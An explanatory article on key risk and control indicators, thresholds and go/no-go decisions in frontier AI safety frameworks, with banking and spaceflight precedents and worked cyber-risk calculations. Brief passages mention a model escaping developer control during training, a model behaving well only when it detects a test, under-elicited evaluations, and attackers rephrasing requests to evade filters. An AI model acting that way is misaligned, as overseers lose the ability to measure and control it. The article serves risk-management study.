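# Key Risk Indicators and Go/No-Go Protocols in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

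## What key risk indicators and go/no-go protocols are

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk. A go/no-go protocol is a set of rules for making a decision based on such indicators. It specifies who decides, what evidence they need, and what happens if the answer is no. Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) use both, mostly under other names, when they decide whether to train a model further, use it in-house or release it.

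Suppose a company fears that criminals could use its next model for cyberattacks that do $500 million of economic damage, and it wants the chance of that to stay below 1% a year. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the company measures the share of tasks the model solves in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. With help from experts, it decides that a model scoring 60% or more needs stronger protection, namely level 3 on a scale of security against theft. The model then scores 63%, so the company can continue work only if level 3 security is in place, and otherwise must stop until it is. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) made up all of these numbers except the 63% as an illustration in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, and they concede that linking capabilities to risks numerically remains difficult.

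The Cybench score is the KRI. The security level is a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. Other KCIs might be the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, or the number of conversations per month in which users persuade the model to ignore its safety training. The 60% is the KRI threshold, the value at which a stated action is required. Level 3 is the corresponding KCI threshold, the minimum that the safeguards must achieve.

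The 1% a year is the risk tolerance, the most risk that the company, or society, will accept. It is a limit on harm in the world, while the 60% KRI threshold is a limit on a test result. A model can score 55% and still push the real risk above 1% a year if the experts misjudged how Cybench scores relate to actual attacks. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, and in early 2025 they knew of no AI developer that had stated one as a probability and a severity.

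Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. This is the risk to compare with the tolerance, so a model with an alarming score may still get a "go" if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### Indicators: from banks and boardrooms

The vocabulary comes from operational risk management, the branch of banking that deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision introduced principles for this work in 2003 and revised them in 2011 and 2021, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*. The 2011 text of the committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* describes how banks use key risk indicators (KRIs) to monitor the main drivers of a risk. Banks often pair them with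 "escalation triggers" that warn when the risk nears a limit and prompt a plan to reduce it. The text also distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before controls are applied, from residual risk, which remains afterward.

Companies outside banking learned about key risk indicators (KRIs) through COSO, a private American body sponsored by accounting and finance associations. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010), written for COSO, describes KRIs as metrics that give an early signal of rising exposure, and contrasts them with key performance indicators (KPIs), which mostly record results. For a firm that sells on credit, last quarter's unpaid bills are a KPI because the customers have already failed to pay. The financial results of its 25 largest customers are a KRI because those results worsen before the customers miss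 payments. In another of the paper's examples, a chain of buffet restaurants tracks petrol prices because it has noticed that families eat out less when petrol costs more. Management decides in advance what level of each KRI will trigger a response and what that response will be.

The same number can be a key risk indicator (KRI), a key performance indicator (KPI) or a key control indicator (KCI), depending on how people use it. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010) illustrates this with a trading floor where one team makes deals, another confirms the details with the other side, and a third settles the payments. The number of unconfirmed deals is a KCI for the confirmation team, because it measures how far their own check has failed. For the dealers it is a KPI, because it counts errors they caused. For the settlement team it is a KRI, because unconfirmed deals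 are more likely to end in a failed payment.

Much the same is true of AI test scores. A high score on difficult programming tasks is a sign of good performance in a launch announcement but may be treated as a sign of risk in a security review. The score becomes a KRI once somebody links it to a particular harm and specifies an action to take when it reaches a particular value.

One part of the banking method does not carry over well to AI. Beasley and colleagues recommend starting from a past or current loss at the organisation and working backwards through the intermediate events to the root cause. Indicators closer to the root cause leave more time to act. An AI company worried about an engineered pandemic has no past AI-assisted case to work back from. It has to imagine how the harm would come about and choose its indicators from that, so any mistake in the imagined route also affects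 what it measures.

Banks do have loss records, but they still found this hard. In 2014 the Basel Committee asked 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions to rate themselves against its principles for managing operational risk. Its *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014) lists key risk and performance indicators among the tools that some banks would need "considerable management effort" to introduce firm-wide. Banks that had stated a tolerance commonly tied it to a backward-looking figure, such as operational losses as a percentage of gross revenue. Supervisors did not check the answers on site, so the banks may well have been doing worse than they reported.

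The term "key risk indicator" has also become slightly less common in banking, its home industry. The Basel Committee's current guideline, *Operational risk* (2026), lists the corresponding tool as "metrics", which banks monitor against agreed thresholds or limits.

### Go/no-go decisions: from the launch pad

Go/no-go protocols come from spaceflight. Before a launch, NASA managers hold a series of meetings and can stop the countdown at any of them. At the Flight Readiness Review, about three days before launch, they certify that final preparations can begin. At the Launch Readiness Review, no later than the day before launch, they close the open items from the earlier meeting and sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness. Under NASA's directive on these reviews, *NPD 8610.24C*, the last step is a poll about five minutes before launch to confirm that the agency is ready.

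Go/no-go decisions can follow fixed rules or rest on judgement. NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* for the Space Shuttle prohibited launch if there was rain in the flight path, and counted even the faintest discernible radar echo as rain. The decision to proceed with Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, required judgement because no single measurement could settle it. Wattles's *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, a March 2026 CNN report on the mission's readiness review, describes how mission managers met over two days, discussed the dangers to the crew and voted to proceed. Protocols for AI models also combine fixed rules with judgement, and a company's choice of which to use for each question matters considerably.

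American law requires launch operators to use a fixed go/no-go protocol. Under the *Flight commit criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must establish and observe criteria that identify each condition that must be met before flight.

Banks also have go/no-go gates, which they call approvals. The Basel Committee expects a bank to review every new product before introducing it, including the residual risk, the controls needed and any change to risk thresholds. In the 2014 self-ratings, only about two thirds of the banks reported that they had fully built risk and control assessments into that process.

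For frontier AI, Campos and colleagues ask that senior managers have "clear go/no-go decision protocols". The phrase comes from spaceflight, but they cite management research on decision-making. They also note that an aircraft becomes dangerous mainly once it flies, whereas an AI model can pose risks before release, for instance if it escapes its developers' control during training or if someone steals it. A single review before the public launch would come too late for those cases. Companies can therefore place decision gates, the points at which a go/no-go decision is due, during training, before their own staff use the model, before release and after it.

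### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework combines these pieces in a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, says it introduced the concept in 2023. The first company policy followed that September. The frameworks mainly address weapons of mass destruction (especially biological ones), large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

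Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether its models have reached them, and to explain what it will do if they have. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

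The Seoul text refers to thresholds on risk, which are closer to a risk tolerance than to a KRI threshold. Most companies then published thresholds on capability, or what a model can do. A company can justify substituting capability for risk if it has a sound account of how capability leads to harm. Without one, it can't show that its capability threshold keeps risk below the level it promised.

The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks. By then, four more companies had joined the commitments. Ten of the twelve frameworks come from original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two are from Magic and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen signatories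 are not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

Some of the published frameworks lack parts that the Seoul commitments called for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, all but those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

### What the companies call them

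Hardly any frontier AI safety frameworks use the term "key risk indicator" (KRI). Campos and colleagues brought it into the discussion of frontier AI to connect company practice with older risk management, which they thought the companies had largely ignored. In their scheme, the most important KRI threshold for an AI developer is the level of a model's capabilities, which most companies already had a term for.

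The table matches the companies' terms to the two indicators, using the policy versions METR excerpted in December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, according to its policy page. The right-hand column is the looser match because a safeguard is a control, while a KCI measures how well a control works.

| Company and framework | Term for a KRI threshold | Term for what a KCI would measure |
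|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Capability Threshold | Required Safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High and Critical capability thresholds | Safeguards, security controls |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Critical Capability Level (CCL) | Mitigation measures |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds | Measures |
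| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high and critical risk levels | Mitigations |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical Capability Threshold | Safeguards |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Capability threshold | Safeguards |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Capability level | Mitigations |

xAI, the ninth company with capability thresholds, comes closest to the language of risk management and writes of "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures". Regulators have added a term of their own: the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act speaks of "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable.

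OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two levels, which covers capabilities that open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind and Amazon use the word in their general name for thresholds. A headline that a model has "reached a critical level" could therefore describe rather different events at different companies.

The term KRI also covers signals that none of these names cover. Campos and colleagues want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime or new tools that make an existing model more capable. After release, they also want developers to track incidents that appear in usage logs. A company that tracks only capability thresholds could miss a rise in risk from a model that has not changed.

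Most of the companies also define their thresholds in words rather than scores. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, is whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, which no test measures directly. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. In the Cybench example, the indicator and the threshold were on the same scale, so checking the threshold only required comparing 63 with 60. When a threshold is written in words, somebody has to judge whether the test results amount to the capability described.

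## Choosing what to measure

Before a company can set a threshold, it has to decide which signals to watch. It can derive them from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a harm, with estimates attached to the steps where possible. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) splits risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and risk estimation, which estimates the scenario's likelihood and severity. The paper treats an AI model's capabilities as a source of risk. A capability score is therefore an input to the risk model, and the output should be in units of harm.

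Breaking a risk down into smaller events can change what people monitor. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the chance of a reactor accident this way. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an article by the research organisation SaferAI, the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The commission partly rejected the findings in 1979, the same year that a chain of such minor events led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

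### From a harm to a test

The company starts by picking a risk domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The domain determines the unit of harm (dollars for cybercrime, perhaps deaths for a pandemic) and how much evidence is available. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies one method to both cyber and biological risk. It gives illustrative figures for cyber but concludes that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a number.

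The next step is to choose a scenario, which needs an attacker, a target and a method of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out SaferAI's method, counts 560 combinations of these for cybercrime, using standard lists. It drops implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favours attacks with a historical record, plus a few novel ones. Suppose the company chooses a criminal group that breaks into a business's network, locks its files and demands a ransom.

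The company then splits the scenario into steps. A fault tree does this by working backwards from the harm. To collect a ransom, the group must get into the network, spread to the machines that matter, and lock the files. All three steps have to succeed, so they meet at an "AND gate", where we multiply each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps worked. The group can get in by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, and those two routes meet at an "OR gate". If the trick works 20% of the time and the flaw 25%, independently of each other, both fail in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of attempts, and the group gets in on the other 40%.

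An event tree starts from a single event and traces what could follow. Suppose an intruder has got into a company's network. The company's monitoring either catches them or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the company either has working backups or has to consider paying a ransom. The branches end in different losses, from a quick clean-up to weeks of lost business, so an event tree is useful for estimating severity.

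SaferAI's method combines the pieces in one product:

Expected harm per year = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × harm per success

Here is an example with invented numbers. Fifty groups each try the attack 10 times a year. They get in 40% of the time, spread in 20% of those cases, and then lock the files and get paid in 90% of the cases where they spread. Each success costs the victim $1 million. The chance of success is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 7.2%, so 500 attempts lead to 36 successful attacks and $36 million of harm. The table shows how that changes if an AI model helps with one thing at a time.

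| What the model's help changes | Successful attacks a year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | $36 million |
| Locking files and getting paid: 90% to 100% | 40 | $40 million |
| Attempts per group: 10 to 20 | 72 | $72 million |
| Spreading through the network: 20% to 60% | 108 | $108 million |

Spreading is the bottleneck, so a model's help could matter most there. Even a perfect assistant for the final step would add only $4 million. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) likewise looks for steps at which attackers without a model rarely succeed.

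Evaluators can also identify bottlenecks by the resources each step takes. According to Murray and colleagues, a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. Success rates can miss savings in time. If a step always works but takes skilled people three weeks, its success rate is already 100%, yet a model that does it in an hour would let the same group attack far more often.

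The last task is to find a test that tracks how much the model helps. For spreading through a network, a good candidate is a cyber range, a mock network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues use results from a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The evaluation gives every model the same way into the network so that results are comparable. A high score is therefore evidence about the 20% in the example, but it provides little evidence about the 40%.

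### Asking experts

SaferAI uses a Delphi survey to estimate how much a given test score changes the odds of a real attack, since nobody can look this up. Experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then estimate again. For each quantity, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. In each question, the experts assume that a certain task is the hardest one a model can solve and that a criminal group has full access to that model, then estimate how likely the group is to succeed at a given step of the attack. Repeating the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty produces a rough curve relating test score to risk.

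Campos and colleagues suggest using a Delphi survey to design the test itself. Experts would say which cybersecurity task a model would have to solve to add 10 percentage points to the probability that a criminal group plants malware in an S&P 500 company. Tasks chosen this way would be tied to an estimate of real-world risk from the start, whereas SaferAI has to work out afterwards what existing benchmarks imply about risk.

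SaferAI also relies on experts to check its estimates for a world without AI. To test this check, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in the best-documented domain.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

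SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public attempt to run this procedure. It covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The team broke attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics". They decided against detailed attack trees because no single network is representative and experts would have had to supply far too many numbers.

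To choose indicators, the team reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench, the benchmark in the earlier example, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions, which are far from a realistic attack, or because another AI model did the scoring.

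Expert time was the main constraint. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small business, because it required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose the most in the amateur phishing scenario. In all nine, the expected harm was higher with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks than with the October 2025 AI. No single factor in the product explained most of the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging. A company that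 tests only whether a model makes attacks succeed more often would miss part of the risk.

The two scenarios in which AI reduced the harm were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues say this is partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of such attackers, and partly because the experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. The second cause is an artefact of the method, so these decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

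On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times larger. If the same pattern holds for the other scenarios, eight of the nine results are too low. The team also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, which pushes the estimates up. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

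The humans weren't entirely reliable either. One estimated a value at a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed methods of this kind. The paper notes that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Accounting for these correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45. The paper also warns that a few chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk, so their total is more like a lower bound. That total can help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that the risk is below a tolerance.

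A commenter named Fabien raised a more basic objection under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. He would show experts the model and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year. He thinks the multiplication leaves out the most important considerations: attacks become more common when they are profitable, defenders spend more when they are losing money, and governments may step in. Experts would take these into account if asked for the total.

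SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who answer a broad question may each be imagining a different attack. They conceded that the biggest drawback is probably that their models are static, and they hope to try both approaches and compare them. Fabien may well be right about the total, but a company can't choose an indicator from a total alone, because it also needs to know which step to test. Asking experts what drives their total would help, though SaferAI argues that an explicit model makes it clearer where the experts disagree.

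### What the different kinds of indicator can show

**Benchmark scores** are cheap, repeatable and comparable across models. Experts can also use them to reason about future models, by asking what would follow if one solved the hardest task. A score shows that a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Some steps also have no suitable benchmark. SaferAI found none for tricking people, so it had to infer a model's usefulness there from its hacking skills.

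Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing models once the models score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how this confused comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Newer, harder benchmarks showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Many of the first benchmarks people used were close to saturated and could have hidden this difference.

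**Human uplift studies** compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. They come closest to measuring the change in a person's chance of success, which the risk model requires. They can also measure time saved. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2023 draft framework treated a model as potentially high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, a criterion OpenAI later removed.

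These studies are slow and expensive, and each one applies to a model that is soon replaced. Researchers also can't recruit a state's best hackers. But the studies may become more necessary, because records of attacks made without AI will become rare as criminals adopt it. Jackson and colleagues expect that recruiting participants may then be the only way to find out what people can do unaided.

**Measures of a model's tendencies** record what a model does when it has a choice, for instance the share of test runs in which it exceeds its instructions. They matter most for scenarios that start with the model's own behaviour rather than a criminal's. For ransomware, the relevant tendency is how readily the model complies with a harmful request, which is closer to a control indicator. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, since the situations differ and a model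 may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Workshop participants raised this "evaluation awareness" as a problem for benchmarks. It is at least as serious for measures of tendencies, because a model can behave well in a test regardless of what it does later, whereas it can only score well on a task it is able to do.

**Incident counts** measure real harm, so they need the least interpretation, but they arrive after the harm and are incomplete. Anterola and colleagues contrast the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024 with an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with an uncertainty range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure also includes spending on defence, but reported losses would still badly underestimate the total. Reports also rarely record whether the attacker used AI, and common databases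 of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's contribution even when other sources have confirmed it.

**External indicators**, such as criminals' use of AI or the arrival of cheaper tools, mainly help estimate the number of groups and the attempts per group in the ransomware example. A developer can see only part of this activity, because its usage logs don't cover criminals who run someone else's model on their own computers. It has to rely on police, security firms and other developers for the rest.

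External changes can also make a scenario obsolete. According to Murray and colleagues, the ransomware group Clop used to steal and lock its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. An indicator of skill at locking files would be of little use against such a group.

### What makes an indicator good

A good indicator tracks a specific step in a harm scenario, and somebody should be able to name that step and explain why a higher value means it is more likely to succeed. Experts told SaferAI that some of its benchmark tasks weren't really relevant to the steps they had to estimate, and the team is now working on adding cyber ranges, incident trackers and other evidence. Even a well-chosen score has to be read alongside who can use the model, because the same model is more dangerous when more people have access to it. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier, which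 is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. It is lower if access is restricted, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

The company must also be able to measure the indicator early enough to act before the harm happens. How early depends on how fast models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two later models substantially exceeded both trends. Suppose a company would need new safeguards once models can handle tasks four times as long as today's, which would take two doublings. It would have 16 months to prepare at the older rate and a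 little over nine at the newer one.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. A developer can avoid the cost of safeguards if its model scores low, and it can get a low score by not trying hard to bring out what the model can do. Private tests make this worse because outsiders can't check the result. But publishing the tasks lets developers train their models on them, which also distorts the score. There is therefore a case for letting an independent evaluator hold the tasks and run the test.

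Satisfying all of these criteria at once is difficult. Incident counts are the most closely tied to harm but come too late, while benchmarks are available early but are several uncertain steps removed from harm. A company that tracks both can at least use one to correct the other. For example, if its benchmark-based model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but losses don't rise the following year, something in the model is wrong.

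### Risks that nobody has thought of

All of this assumes that someone has imagined the harm. A risk that nobody has thought of has no scenario and therefore no indicator, so all of a company's indicators could be below their thresholds while the real danger goes unmeasured. Murray and colleagues accept that their method can't handle entirely novel AI-enabled threats and that these need a different approach.

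Campos and colleagues address this with open-ended red teaming, in which experts explore a model for any danger that the risk model left out, rather than trying to make it do specific harmful things as in ordinary red teaming. Both the developer's own staff and outside groups should do this, and the developer should commit not to suppress what the outside groups find. Serious findings lead to a new round of risk modelling and, if necessary, new indicators.

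Their example is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Early worries about biological weapons centred on what a model had learned in training. But a model that can read long documents could also help with material the user supplies, even if the developer had kept that material out of the training data. A test of what the model learned in training would miss this risk. A red team that noticed the gap could prompt the developer to also test what the model can do with documents supplied by the user.

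Another approach is to search for hazards more systematically before testing begins. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues for identifying the hazards that a system's features could create, alone or in combination. It starts from a catalogue of those features, including the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. This method depends less on which attacks people already talk about, but Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

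Both replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Red teamers can find a new way to misuse the model they are testing, but they are less likely to find a harm that appears only when millions of people use it or when it interacts with other AI systems. They also need a model to test. Campos and colleagues want most risk modelling finished before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build. If a red team finds a new danger during training, the company may have an indicator for it but no safeguard ready.

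## Setting the threshold and the safeguards it requires

Once a company has an indicator, it must decide which value will trigger stronger safeguards and how strong those safeguards have to be. It has to make these decisions together because, as Campos and colleagues describe, any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. For example, a company that wants to build a very capable model while accepting very little risk needs excellent safeguards. If it can't build them, it has to settle for a less capable model or accept more risk.

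Campos and colleagues think the safeguards will often be fixed, because few exist for the most serious risks. In that case, a company can mainly vary how capable its models are.

### How the 60% threshold aged

The invented example from Campos and colleagues required level 3 security once a model scored 60% on Cybench. Real models have since far exceeded that score. According to Murray and colleagues, leading models solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, when Campos and colleagues published the example, and the best score was 55% by that October. In its April 2026 system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues give a lower figure for the benchmark, about 93% in July 2026.

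Cybench can therefore no longer show which of the best models need more than level 3 security, and Anthropic no longer considers it informative enough about frontier models.

Anterola and colleagues exclude Cybench for the same reason and propose a series of thresholds instead. A model reaches the lowest one when it can complete the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model managed this before 2026, when GPT-5.5 did it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The higher thresholds are for models that find software vulnerabilities on their own, and for models that break into well-defended targets from start to finish. A company could pair each higher threshold with stronger safeguards, so it wouldn't need a new plan each time a test became too easy for models.

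A usable threshold also has to specify how the test is run. Even "60% on Cybench" is ambiguous, because Cybench's leaderboard lists separate scores for models working without guidance and models guided through subtasks. Anterola and colleagues would also set the amount of compute for each attempt, since models get further in the simulated attack when they can use more.

### A worked example

This example illustrates the three-way relationship with invented numbers. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year each attempt one attack that would cause $500 million of damage if it succeeded. With the model's help, an attempt has a probability p = 0.5% of success. The safeguards block a share b of the attempts, and a blocked attempt always fails.

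An attempt gets past the safeguards with probability 1 − b and then succeeds with probability p, so its overall chance of success is p(1 − b). Its chance of failure is 1 − p(1 − b). If there are N independent attempts, we multiply that chance by itself N times to get the chance that they all fail. The yearly risk is the chance that at least one succeeds:

Yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p(1 − b))^N

With no safeguards, b is zero and the risk is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. Reducing the risk to a tolerance of 1% requires safeguards that block about 90% of attempts. The table shows the results when the company starts from a different pair of numbers.

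| What the company fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1%, p of 0.5% | Safeguards must block about 90% of attempts |
| Tolerance of 1%, safeguards that block 80% | p can be at most about 0.25% |
| p of 0.5%, safeguards that block 80% | The company accepts a risk of about 2% a year |

The KRI threshold is the test score at which experts think p reaches the level in the table. That score comes from the risk model. The last row describes companies that choose their safeguards without stating a tolerance. Campos and colleagues argue that these companies' choice of safeguards still implies a tolerance, but that most outsiders can't tell what it is.

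If the experts were wrong and p is really 1%, safeguards that block 90% of attempts would leave a yearly risk of about 2%, twice the tolerance. The company would need to block about 95%, which means halving the number of attempts that get through. When the risk is small, it is roughly N × p × (1 − b), so doubling N instead of p would also require 95%. If p were ten times the original estimate, the company would need to block 99%. Errors of that size are plausible, given that SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten in their estimates of the increase in risk.

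### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each group gets one try, but real attackers can try again. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and a group rewords its request ten times. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the group gets past the filter 65% of the time. That lowers b from 90% to 35% and raises the yearly risk to over 6%. A company that measures b on single requests could badly overestimate its safeguards.

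Attempts aren't really independent either, because if one group finds a way around the safeguards and posts it online, others can copy it. Suppose the safeguards block every attempt in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth. They still block 90% of attempts on average, and the yearly risk is still about 1%. But two or more successful attacks in the same year are roughly ten times as likely as they would be if attempts succeeded independently.

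The formula also assumes that every success is equally bad and that the number of attempts is fixed. But more groups may try once they hear that the model works, and fewer may try if they know the safeguards are good. Some groups would have succeeded without the model, so the company has to choose a baseline if it wants to count only the marginal risk.

Finally, the formula assumes that every attacker goes through the company's safeguards. Someone who steals the model doesn't have to.

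### Three kinds of control indicator

Campos and colleagues want companies to have KCIs for three kinds of safeguard: containment, deployment measures and assurance processes.

Containment means controlling who can get hold of the model, mainly through information security. This is hard to measure on a continuous scale. One proposal is to use security levels that reflect how difficult the model would be for various kinds of attacker to steal, and to have outsiders audit these levels before anyone treats them as valid.

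Containment needs its own KCI because the company's filter can't reduce the risk from a stolen model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone steals the model at the start of the year and gives all 20 groups a copy without safeguards. If that happened, the yearly risk would be 9.5%. Taking the chance of theft into account, a company with a 90% filter faces a risk of about 1.4%, above its 1% tolerance. It would have to raise the filter's success rate to about 94.5% or make theft less likely. If the chance of theft were above 10.5%, even a perfect filter would leave the risk above 1%.

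Deployment measures limit the harm from using the model. They include filters on requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and checks on customers' identities. In the worked example, b is a deployment KCI. Measuring b properly takes more than one test. Anterola and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would need, including how often identity checks let the wrong people in, how often users evade monitoring, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts.

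A KCI threshold can let the company choose how to reach the required level. Two filters that each block 70% of attempts would together block 91% if their failures were independent, which meets the threshold in the original example. If the same disguised requests get past both filters, the total stays at 70%. The company therefore has to test the safeguards together rather than calculate their combined effect from separate tests.

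Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model won't cause harm even though it could. Companies need this evidence once a model is too capable for capability tests to show that it is safe. Campos and colleagues suggest one KCI based on the percentage of a model's internal components that researchers can accurately reverse-engineer. It isn't clear how to convert that percentage into a probability of harm. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that could give strong safety guarantees for large language models. If controlling a risk depends on such a process, the KCI threshold may currently be impossible for any company to meet.

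### Sharing a risk budget

A company faces several risks at once, so it can't allocate its whole risk tolerance to cyberattacks. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that the company divides among capabilities, with advice from experts on the expected benefits of each. A company that wants its model to be especially good at programming might allocate more to cyber misuse and less to biology.

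Dividing the budget makes each limit stricter. If the company in the worked example has a total tolerance of 1% and allots half of it to cyberattacks, its safeguards must block about 95% of attempts, not 90%.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case from American rocket launches. The rules used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but an operator with very little toxic risk can now accept somewhat more risk from debris. An AI company could combine its limits in the same way if it measured all its risks in the same unit. This is difficult when some estimates are in dollars and others are in deaths.

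The same problem arises between companies. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If five companies each allow themselves an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 4.9%. No company can solve this by managing its own risk well, so somebody has to divide the total among them.

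### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold that companies and regulators can set. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm, capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and compute thresholds concern how much computation was used to train it. A risk threshold in this sense is the same as a risk tolerance.

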